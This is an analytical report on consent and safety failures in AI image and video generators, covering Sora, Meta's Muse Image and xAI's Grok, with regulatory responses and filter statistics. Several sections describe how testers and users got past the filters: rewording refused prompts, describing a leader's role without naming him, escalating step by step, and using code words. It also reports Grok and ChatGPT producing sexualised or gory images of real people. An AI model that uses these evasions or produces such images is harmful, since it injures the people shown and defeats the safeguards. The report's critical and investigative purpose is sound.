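OpenAI applied its consent rule only to living people, a limit it had not mentioned in its launch documents. It wrote in the system card that Sora did not support generating public figures from text, with no exception for the dead. But Michigan Public reported that users could make videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Either OpenAI never meant "public figures" to include historical ones, or its filters failed to catch them. OpenAI later argued that there are "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, which suggests that it allowed these videos deliberately.

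Sora users made fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racial stereotypes. His daughter, Bernice King, asked people to stop, as Zelda Williams had done after videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams, spread. On 16 October, OpenAI and the King estate announced that OpenAI had "paused" videos of King at the estate's request while it strengthened its guardrails for historical figures. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. following a request* noted that this wording implied the videos might return.

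OpenAI also announced that the estates or authorised representatives of other dead people could ask it to stop using those people's likenesses. This opt-out gave the dead less protection than the opt-in rule gave the living. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI had not made clear who counted as a historical figure or whether it would decide each request separately. Rosenberg objects that the approach makes families search for misuse and request its removal after much of the damage has been done. In California, heirs own the rights to a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, so OpenAI could often have found somebody to ask beforehand.

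There are good reasons for a looser rule for the dead, who cannot give permission themselves. An opt-in rule controlled by estates would let heirs veto satire and documentaries. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, an article on the University of North Carolina's law journals site, discusses AI ethicist Olivia Gambelin's complaint that OpenAI used a "trial and error by firehose approach" instead of setting restrictions from the start. The article calls her criticism fair but says it is unclear which restrictions OpenAI should have chosen. OpenAI could at least have accepted requests from estates on the first day, since it adopted that rule 16 days later.

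### Copyrighted characters began as opt-out

At first, Sora could generate a copyrighted fictional character unless the rightsholder objected. OpenAI would not accept a blanket objection covering all of a studio's or artist's works. Rightsholders had to report specific violations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*. The app soon filled with clips of characters from *South Park*, *Dragon Ball Z* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

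On 3 October, three days after launch, Sam Altman announced that rightsholders would get "more granular control", similar to the opt-in rule for likeness. Studios did not yet have the new controls. In the post, which Cartoon Brew reprinted in full, Altman said the change would come "soon" and warned that some characters might still get through. He also proposed sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear.

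Three days later, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, complained that infringing videos had "proliferated" and said OpenAI was responsible for preventing them (*MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2*, 2025). By 20 October OpenAI had promised to block well-known characters from its public feed and remove existing videos that broke the rule. In November Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had set up guardrails against generating well-known characters without their owners' consent. The company was still answering complaints from a Japanese trade association that represents Studio Ghibli and several video game makers.

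Studios could sue under copyright law and had the money to do so, which may explain why OpenAI announced this change so quickly. An opt-in rule also gave OpenAI a basis for licensing deals. Disney later agreed to bring its characters to Sora, but the deal ended when OpenAI closed the product.

Of the four changes that OpenAI announced in October 2025, only its response to Cranston left the rule as it was.

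| Date | Who or what | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner objected | Control similar to opt-in promised "soon" | Rule |
| 5 October | People with cameos | Owner chose who could use the cameo | Owner could also restrict how | Rule |
| 16 October | Dead people | Allowed | King blocked; other estates could opt out | Rule |
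| 20 October | Living people without cameos | Opt-in, with failures | Opt-in, with stronger guardrails | Enforcement |

### Meta's three-day opt-out

Muse Image, which Meta released on 7 July 2026, let users put someone in a picture by entering that person's Instagram username. Meta's announcement said people could "bring specific Instagram profiles right into your images" (quoted in Tubefilter, 2026). Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that the feature worked with any adult's public account unless the account holder opted out, and that Meta did not notify people when somebody used their likeness. Account holders who missed the news might never have known they could opt out.

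Meta said it had built in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. But critics objected to harmless pictures too, because Meta had not asked the people shown. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and the talent agency CAA demanded "clear, documented consent". On 9 July SAG-AFTRA urged all Instagram users to opt out. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey) quotes the union as saying it would accept nothing less than "a clear and conspicuous opt-in".

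Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said the feature had "missed the mark". Meta gave the date and time of the change and explained what it had removed, whereas OpenAI reworded its Sora launch post without saying so. But Meta also edited the original text, so readers now need reports from the time, such as Tubefilter's, to see how Meta had promoted the feature.

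The withdrawal may not have affected pictures that users had already made. According to the summary in OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), withdrawing consent did not remove them. This is weak evidence, because the summary is AI-generated and describes Muse Video as already using Instagram photos, although Meta was still developing it. However, Meta didn't mention deleting any pictures in its update.

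Muse Image also still accepts photographs, and Meta's post describes no consent check for the people in them. A user could presumably save a picture from a public account and upload it. If so, users can still use strangers' faces, although Meta has removed a shortcut for doing so and no longer encourages it.

Unlike Meta, OpenAI has not backed away from its opt-out for public figures in ChatGPT. Meta's feature affected far more people, including actors with large audiences and a union that could organise a protest within two days.

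### What happened to consent when Sora closed?

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, one day after it published the new safety page. It closed the app on 26 April and scheduled the API to close on 24 September. The consent failures do not seem to have caused the closure. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power and that its research team would work on simulation for robotics. OpenAI had expanded the API on 12 March and added a video editor on 19 March, according to TechInformed (2026), so it was still investing in Sora days before the announcement.

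After the app closed, nobody could use it to put a cameo in a new video, and developers had complained that the API did not support cameos. Cameo owners therefore had little further need to withdraw permission. But they also lost the ability to find and delete videos that other people had already made with their cameos.

OpenAI said on its help page about the closure that it would permanently delete the data from a person's use of Sora after any final period for exporting videos. This should include the face and voice recordings used for cameos, which would benefit the people recorded. The page gives no date for the deletion.

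OpenAI also advised users to export their videos "as soon as possible". Those videos presumably included some that used other people's cameos, and the help page doesn't mention any way for those people to object. The advice was reasonable for anyone who wanted to keep their work, but it probably increased the number of copies that cameo owners couldn't see or delete.

Getting videos removed also became harder. OpenAI had promised to honour requests from creators who believed a Sora video infringed their work, and had let users report videos for abuse in the app. The closure page covers exports, deletion and refunds, but not complaints about videos still circulating. Even before the closure, OpenAI could remove videos only from its own service, so someone who appears in a copy on TikTok has to ask TikTok to remove it.

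It is also unclear what will happen to the internal tools that OpenAI said could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", because the closure page does not mention them. Searches of this kind compare a clip with stored material, so deleting users' videos could make the tools useless unless OpenAI keeps fingerprints of the videos. The public never had access to the tools, so a man whose employer had seen a fake video of him shoplifting could not use them to prove that it came from Sora. OpenAI could have offered to check clips at the request of the people shown in them, and to keep doing so after the app closed.

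Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, told The Verge that "The consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone." Field (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that Gregory was angry that companies seemed to change course for business reasons and not because of harm. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished parts of the article under a headline that described the criticism as about a "lack of redress".

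Gregory's quoted remarks are mainly about people no longer knowing whether to believe what they see online, a problem no takedown procedure could reverse. The narrower complaint about redress is also fair, because OpenAI's closure page offered no help to people who appeared in videos against their will. People who had made videos got 33 days' notice, an export tool and refund instructions.

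## What happened when Grok's safeguards were added after the harm?

xAI released Grok Imagine in the summer of 2025 with a mode for sexual content and few working limits on whom it could show. Most of its restrictions came in January 2026, after users had made millions of sexualised images of real people. Such images then became much rarer in Grok's public posts on X, the social network that belongs to the same group. But at the end of January, Reuters reporters could still get them from the Grok chatbot in two-thirds of their attempts.

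### "Spicy" mode and the rule about real people

Grok Imagine launched with four video presets: Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy. eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* described an early beta for selected users, with a waitlist for others and a public launch expected in October. In a letter asking for an investigation, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) noted that the tool had been free to all users since 7 August, so staged access ended about two months earlier than expected.

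xAI's stated position was that Grok could undress invented adults but not real people. Its owner, Elon Musk, said Grok was "supposed [to] allow upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). X and xAI later told Canada's privacy regulator that sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people broke their policies.

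Grok Imagine's rule about real people was failing in practice even in its first days. A reporter for The Verge asked for pictures of Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella music festival, then turned one of them into a video. The video showed her topless on the first try, though the reporter had not asked for nudity.

One restriction did seem to work at launch. When the Consumer Federation of America tested the tool on 11 August, the tool did not offer the Spicy preset for uploaded photographs of real people, but it still made nude videos from pictures it had generated itself. The restriction therefore gave private people some protection but gave almost none to celebrities, whom Grok could depict without a photograph.

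### Editing strangers' photographs on X

*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, describes three ways users could reach Grok's image generator by the end of 2025: Grok's own website and app, a chatbot inside X, and the @Grok account, which anyone could mention in a public thread on X. Pictures from the first two stayed private unless the user shared a link, but @Grok posted its pictures in the thread, where everyone could see them, including the person in the photograph.

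xAI had made the editing of other people's photographs steadily easier. It let @Grok generate images in March 2025 and edit them about a month later. In July it switched to the Grok Imagine model, which was better at preserving a person's face during an edit. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other users had posted.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok, although X had built it into the network.

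In the last week of December, requests to undress people flooded X. AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that @Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering by content. Its report, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), says that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people were women. About 2% of all the images showed someone who appeared to be under 18, though not necessarily in minimal attire, and 6% showed public figures. There were more than 350 of these public figures, and a third were politicians. The report also says that 95% of mentions of @Grok were replies to somebody else's post.

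Three estimates of the total volume roughly agree.

| Source of the estimate | Period | Sexualised images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, deepfake researcher | 24 hours in early January | About 160,000 | 6,700 |
| The New York Times | Nine days | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million | 11,400 |

Oh's figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The newspaper's estimate, from an article entered in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), amounts to 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted. The highest of the three counts is less than twice the lowest, which is fairly good agreement given that they cover different days and probably used different definitions of a sexualised image. For comparison, the newspaper noted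 that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, had hosted 43,000 videos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that more than 23,000 of the Grok images showed children.

X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who got round Grok's safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". Some users may well have used code words, but AI Forensics found that they did not need to, because plain requests worked. Reuters reporters later succeeded with plain requests too.

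### The paywall and the January pledge

The companies told the Canadian regulator that their investigation began on 28 December. The same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16. A few days later, those responsible for Grok promised a fix, but heise online's *X fails to intervene* reports that users could still make such images at noon on 3 January. Musk warned that day that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, but his warning did not change what Grok would produce.

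On 9 January X limited @Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, whose share of the images rose from 22% to virtually all. If they kept making images at the same rate and nobody new subscribed, the paywall would have cut the total by 78%. But subscribers could still make images that undressed a colleague, and AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

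X announced a direct restriction on 14 January, 17 days after the companies began investigating. The Record's *Elon Musk's X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* reports that X's Safety account promised changes to stop Grok from creating sexualised images of people without their consent. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the block on editing real people into revealing clothing applied worldwide to the @Grok account, but applied to other versions of Grok only where such images were illegal. The restriction therefore still allowed users of those other versions to make such images in countries without such a law.

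PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* reported that week that the standalone app was still generating explicit images. Ofcom (2026), which enforces online safety law in Britain, nevertheless called the announcement "a welcome development" the day after it was made, but kept open the investigation it had begun on 12 January.

### Why did sexualised images on X become rarer?

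When AI Forensics sampled @Grok's images again on 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% showed people in minimal attire, down from 53% about two weeks earlier. That fall is too large to plausibly be chance, but the announcement can't have caused it, because X made it at the very end of the sampling period.

The most likely explanation for the fall is that X or xAI tightened the filters before telling anyone. The paywall may also have helped by changing who requested images. But the paywall alone would explain the fall only if fewer than 10% of subscribers' images had shown people in minimal attire beforehand, compared with at least 65% of other users' images. Such a gap is possible but hard to believe. Some people may also have stopped requesting such images because of public anger or Musk's threat of consequences.

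The number of pictures @Grok posted of people in minimal attire probably fell even more steeply than their share did. If the paywall did cut output by 78%, and the share fell from 53% to 10%, the number fell by about 96%. This is a rough calculation, since nobody outside the companies seems to have published a count for mid-January that is comparable with the earlier ones.

"Minimal attire" is also an imperfect measure of abuse. It includes a picture of an invented person on a beach and excludes other kinds of humiliation, such as an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. Changes in the share of such images are still informative if AI Forensics classified both samples the same way.

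The group's findings for the standalone website and app were much worse. It analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. There were also deepfakes of politicians, and images of people who might have been minors, which AI Forensics reported to French authorities. The sample shows that Grok would produce far more explicit material there than on X. It can't show what most people did with the app, because outsiders can see a conversation only if the user has shared its link.

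### Reuters asks twice

Reuters tested the Grok chatbot instead of the public account. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They made up scenarios in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, according to *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the Irish Examiner article that carried the results.

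Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests that reporters made between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the picture would be used to degrade the person. One London reporter asked for a bikini picture of a shy male colleague. The reporter then told Grok that the colleague had been abused as a child and asked for a more outrageous pose, and Grok made two.

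The reporters sent nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. Other companies had therefore already built filters that could block such requests, so Grok's failures can't be blamed on an unsolved technical problem.

A second round on 27 and 28 January produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. The success rate had fallen from 82% to 67%, which might look like progress. The usual way to check is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates:

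- The first rate is 45/55 = 0.818 and the second is 29/43 = 0.674, a difference of 0.144.
- The standard error of the difference is √(0.818 × 0.182/55 + 0.674 × 0.326/43) = 0.088.
- The interval is 0.144 ± 1.96 × 0.088, or about −3 to +32 percentage points.

The results are therefore compatible with a large improvement, no change, or a slight worsening. Reuters would have needed about 140 attempts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 82% to 67%. Even this is optimistic, because the calculation assumes the attempts were independent. Some were follow-up requests in the same conversation, and Grok may have been more likely to produce a picture after it had already produced one.

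The two rounds also do not compare Grok before and after the pledge, since the first began on the day X announced it. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything between the rounds. The second round does show that the chatbot was still failing two weeks after the announcement. Based on that round alone, the 95% interval for Grok's true rate of compliance with prompts like these is about 53% to 81%.

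Even the 24 attempts across both rounds that produced no sexualised image of the person offered limited reassurance, because only seven led to a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew somebody else. Filters may have caused some of these results, but others may have been ordinary malfunctions.

The sex of the person in the photograph may also have affected the results. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the new safeguards stopped some obvious requests but creative prompts still got through. If xAI had concentrated on pictures of women, a test with more photographs of men would have made Grok look worse. Reuters gave no separate figures for men and women.

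xAI's only response to Reuters was the message "Legacy Media Lies", which it sent repeatedly. Engadget described the same words as an automatic reply to journalists. The company offered no competing measurement, so the Reuters figures remain the best public evidence of how the chatbot behaved that month.

### From the pledge to the summer

Apple had more power over xAI than the reporters did, because it could remove Grok from its App Store. In a letter to US senators, Apple said it had found violations and then reviewed updates submitted by X and xAI. According to The Free Press Journal's *Apple Accuses Elon Musk's X App Of 'Still' Making Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (2026), Apple decided that the X app had substantially resolved its problems but rejected the first Grok update as insufficient. Apple approved a later version once it judged that Grok had substantially improved.

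This is some of the clearest evidence that outside pressure made xAI tighten its safeguards beyond its first attempt. It also supports the other findings that the X app improved before standalone Grok did. But it doesn't show how well the approved version worked, because "substantially improved" doesn't specify how often the safeguards still failed.

In April, NBC reported that Grok was still producing sexualised deepfakes. X replied that its rules still strictly prohibited users from generating "non-consensual explicit deepfakes" and from using its tools to undress real people, and that xAI had "extensive safeguards".

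In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some were animated or obviously synthetic, but others were photorealistic. According to IBTimes UK, X and xAI did not reply to WIRED's questions, but the material soon disappeared from Grok's website, and X removed the posts containing it for breaking its rules.

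WIRED's findings are better evidence of poor moderation than of how the filters were working in June. Grok's website hides when an image was made, so some of the pictures may have been older than the January restrictions. Others had appeared on X only days earlier, so at least some were probably new. Either way, xAI was hosting pictures that broke its own rules and removed them only after a reporter asked.

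Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and such images had become noticeably less common on X. Users of Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the stricter moderation. These users have little reason to invent such complaints, so the complaints are useful, if unsystematic, evidence that the filters had become harder to get around. But Henry Ajder, who has studied sexual deepfakes for nearly a decade, thought Grok still fell short of other mainstream tools, and most of the rival tools WIRED tried blocked the magazine's prompts.

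xAI did not give up sexual content as such. Its terms in June still warned that Grok might generate "sexual situations", while banning its use for abuse. SpaceX, which had become the parent company of both xAI and X in February, told potential investors in May that Grok's more permissive modes carried a heightened risk of "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok. A generator that makes no nudity can reject every naked picture, whereas Grok's filters had to work out whether the person in it was real.

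### What have regulators and courts achieved?

Governments reacted within days, but by early December 2026 few of their actions had led to a binding result.

| Authority | Action | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Blocked Grok in January 2026 | Indonesia has lifted its block |
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January | Open; narrowed to illegal content on 14 October |
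| Canada's privacy commissioner | Opened complaints against X and xAI on 15 January | Upheld on 11 June, without power to enforce |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation into X on 26 January | No outcome after ten months |
| Minnesota | Banned tools that undress identifiable people from 1 August | Appeals court blocked the law |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued Musk's companies on 23 November | Pending |

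The British and European investigations concentrate on X, although standalone Grok had the weaker safeguards. Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). AI Forensics also warned that the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, did not cover Grok's website and apps. Under that reading, a company could satisfy a regulator by cleaning up its social network while leaving the same capability available elsewhere. Vergnolle disputes this reading of the EU law, arguing that Grok is either part of X's service or closely enough related that X should have assessed it.

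Ofcom announced in February that its staff would test X and the Grok chatbot on X with their own accounts and devices. This could have been the large, repeated test that the Reuters reporters had no means to run, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, gives no results from these tests. Ofcom dropped the part of the case about protecting children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks that had little to do with the original Grok reports. Ofcom is still investigating intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

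Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, investigated X and xAI and reached a conclusion in 147 days. The companies argued that users were responsible for the pictures because users chose the photographs and wrote the prompts. Dufresne rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. He found that they needed the express consent of the people shown and had no process for obtaining it. He said the safeguards "should’ve been put in place at the outset", according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

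The commissioner accepted that the companies now had several layers of safeguards but found that they had not shown the safeguards worked. X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, but xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes from standalone Grok, so it could not show that they were becoming rarer. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports that the commissioner recommended suspending Grok on X until it had comprehensive safeguards but could not compel the companies to do so. The companies disputed his findings but agreed to some of his recommendations.

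xAI took its view of who was responsible to court in July, when it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes this as the first such case. Later that month the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports. A court order would give her what X's announcement in January did not, a protection that the company could not withdraw whenever it liked.

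xAI also challenged Minnesota's law, which made developers and website operators responsible if they allowed users to create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts. The law had been in force for about two months when an appeals court blocked it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Opposing the law doesn't prove that xAI wanted to permit such pictures, since a company can object to how a ban is written or whom it makes liable. But with the law blocked, people in Minnesota had to rely more heavily on safeguards that xAI could change.

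Virginia's lawsuit deals most directly with the January pledge. The state argues that X's statements about stopping users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes were "false, deceptive or misleading", because users could still make such images through the standalone app and website. Virginia also alleges that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded prompts for evading Grok's limits. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law.

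Whether that argument succeeds may depend on exactly what X promised. The worldwide part of its pledge covered only the @Grok account, so pictures from the standalone app did not necessarily contradict it. But a reader who saw only the headline, that X would stop Grok from undressing people, would have had good reason to expect the pledge to cover more.

xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave a fuller answer to the lawsuits than it had given Reuters in January. In a statement quoted by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, it said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It also said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. The January pledge had gone further, since it also covered revealing clothes such as bikinis, which are not explicit.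 A statement to the press doesn't show that the company has narrowed its rule, but it leaves unclear whether the company still stands by the broader promise.

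## Do filters that remain in place still work?

OpenAI's own tests suggest that its filters stop most of the videos and images that break its rules. But outsiders have obtained deceptive, violent and sexual pictures from its generators with little effort, sometimes after OpenAI had announced a fix. Both results can be true because a filter can catch most hostile attempts and still fail against someone who keeps trying, and some harmful pictures contain nothing a filter can recognise as forbidden. Most of the known weaknesses seem to have existed at release, and there is little evidence that filters got worse while companies left them unchanged.

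### What OpenAI measured on Sora 2

For the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI tested its filters on videos made from thousands of hostile prompts. It reported the share of unsafe videos that the filters blocked ("not_unsafe") and the share of harmless videos that they let through ("not_overrefuse"). A filter that blocked everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so neither figure means much alone.

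The last two columns of the table follow from OpenAI's blocking rates.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos let through | Unsafe videos missed per 1,000 | Chance of at least one miss in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 40 | 33% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 16 | 15% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 3 | 3% |
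| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 49 | 39% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 45 | 37% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 32 | 28% |

At a blocking rate of 98.4%, filters against sexual videos that use somebody's likeness let through 16 of 1,000 hostile attempts. Someone who tries ten times has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that the filters stop all ten attempts is 0.984^10, or about 85%. After 43 attempts, the chance of at least one success is slightly better than even.

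This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful. If 16 prompts in every 1,000 always got past the filters and the rest never did, someone who picked a prompt at random and repeated it ten times would have a 1.6% chance of success, not 15%. But anyone who found one of the 16 could use it every time and post it on a forum for others. Real filters probably fall between these two extremes. Greene and two co-authors found that DALL·E 3's refusals varied from week to week, so repeating a refused prompt sometimes works.

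Real users also learn from refusals and change their wording, which makes them more likely to get past the filters, although OpenAI can reduce their chances by penalising accounts that keep breaking the rules. The 15% may also be too high because OpenAI counted only what the filters caught in finished videos, and a Sora user had to get past the filters on prompts too.

### NewsGuard's 20 false claims

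On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Sora 2's launch, two NewsGuard analysts asked it for videos of 20 false claims that had recently spread online. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, report that Sora made videos for 11 of them on the first attempt. When it refused, the analysts reworded the request up to twice, which brought the total to 16, or 80%. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with an invented presenter reading the claim. Sora made videos for all five of the claims that came from Russian influence operations.

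With so few claims, the 95% interval around that 80% runs from roughly 58% to 92%. NewsGuard also left out six claims about named officials because Sora's policy was to refuse videos of public figures. Its result therefore applies to falsehoods about events, companies and unnamed people.

The test also gives a rough check on the assumption that attempts are independent. If every attempt had a 55% chance of success, three attempts per claim should have produced videos for about 18 of the 20 claims (20 × (1 − 0.45³)). Sora made videos for 16, even though the analysts were rewording their requests to evade the filters. The shortfall could be chance, but it would be expected if the filters blocked some subjects more firmly than others. Of the four claims that Sora refused on every attempt, two were false medical stories and one was about the National Guard pepper-spraying protesters.

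NewsGuard's 80% and OpenAI's 1.6% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the filters became much less effective within two weeks. OpenAI measured the share of unsafe videos that its filters missed. NewsGuard measured the share of claims for which it could get a video in up to three attempts, using the finished product. More importantly, OpenAI's table has no category for false news. A video in which a Coca-Cola spokesperson announces that the company will not sponsor the Super Bowl contains no nudity, blood or hatred, and a filter that examines its frames and soundtrack cannot detect that the announcement never happened.

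OpenAI acknowledged in its system card at launch that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and is hard for classifiers to detect. It meant its provenance marks to reduce the remaining risk. But NewsGuard found three Sora videos that had gone viral as supposed evidence of police pepper-spraying left-wing protesters, and many viewers seemed to believe them even though they still had the Sora logo.

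OpenAI's spokesman, Niko Felix, told NewsGuard that the company's policies prohibited misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that it acted on misuse it detected. So for false news, OpenAI relied largely on detecting misuse after someone had made the video.

NewsGuard's analysts also got around the public-figure block on 10 October, when they obtained a lookalike of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by describing his role instead of naming him. The same request failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October, and the filters also blocked similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness by then, though the first success could have been luck.

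### A filter score depends on what it counts

OpenAI's later tests of its image generators help show why a high percentage can be misleading. The company's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives results for a standard mode and for a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before producing an image.

| Mode | Images from hostile prompts | Images that broke the rules | Caught by filters | Missed by filters | Safe results overall |
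|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,112 | 685 | 658 (96.1%) | 27 (3.9%) | 99.1% |
| Thinking | 6,944 | 464 | 406 (87.5%) | 58 (12.5%) | 99.2% |

In thinking mode, the filters missed three times as large a share of the forbidden images. Users were no more likely to see one, because the model turned more of the hostile requests into harmless pictures, which left the filters fewer forbidden images to catch. Those that remained may also have been harder to recognise. Sora's 98.4% is best compared with the 96.1% and 87.5%, since all three are shares of material that broke the rules. Companies have an obvious incentive to quote the 99% instead because it is higher.

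In September 2026 OpenAI retested Images 2.0 as a baseline for the two new Images 2.5 models. Of the hostile prompts to Images 2.0, 1.64% produced a forbidden image that the user would have seen, compared with about 0.9% in April. The increase may not mean the safeguards weakened, because OpenAI reported the outcomes differently in the two cards and did not say that the prompts were the same.

The September results are more useful for comparing Images 2.0 with its successors, because all three models were tested on the same prompts. The new models let through 1.09% and 1.41%, slightly less than the 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in these failure rates is statistically significant. This is because there were so few failures. The percentages for sexual images fit one, two and four failures from 193 prompts, and those for political images fit one, two and three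 from 282. The test gives no sign that the newer generators were worse protected, but a test this small could easily have missed a modest decline.

### What did outside testers find in 2026?

Grok was not the only chatbot used to make sexualised pictures. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, relayed a WIRED report that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. They exchanged techniques in a Reddit thread that has since been deleted. This was in December 2025, just before requests to undress people flooded X.

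Early in 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, led ChatGPT step by step from mild nudity to more explicit images, then put public figures' faces on them, according to the security firm Malwarebytes. OpenAI said it had solved the problem. In June, Mindgard found that it could still use ChatGPT to make nude deepfakes of real people, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), summarising a BBC report.

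That BBC report was mainly about another weakness. Mindgard slightly altered a popular prompt meant to produce something funny, and ChatGPT responded with gory scenes and sexual violence that the prompt had not asked for. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* noted that this happened despite safeguards added after disclosures in January. OpenAI said it had added further measures to block such requests. Mindgard replied that small changes to the prompt still got past them.

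This failure is harder to excuse than the false news videos. Although a prompt filter might reasonably pass a request that looks harmless, OpenAI also checks each finished image, and a picture of a victim covered in blood should be recognisable without any knowledge of current events. Mindgard's findings do not provide a failure rate, because the news reports omit the number of attempts it made. Mindgard also has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

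In July, Mindgard found that the same technique made Grok produce images of nude women and bloody body parts. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that the technique still worked for the researchers over the weekend before publication, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both results are possible if each attempt has only a small chance of success. xAI did not respond to Axios.

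It is less clear whether Grok broke a rule. xAI allows some sexual content, but its terms tie such output to suggestive requests, and this request was not explicit. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people, which xAI's rules forbid, but Axios did not report a test of that.

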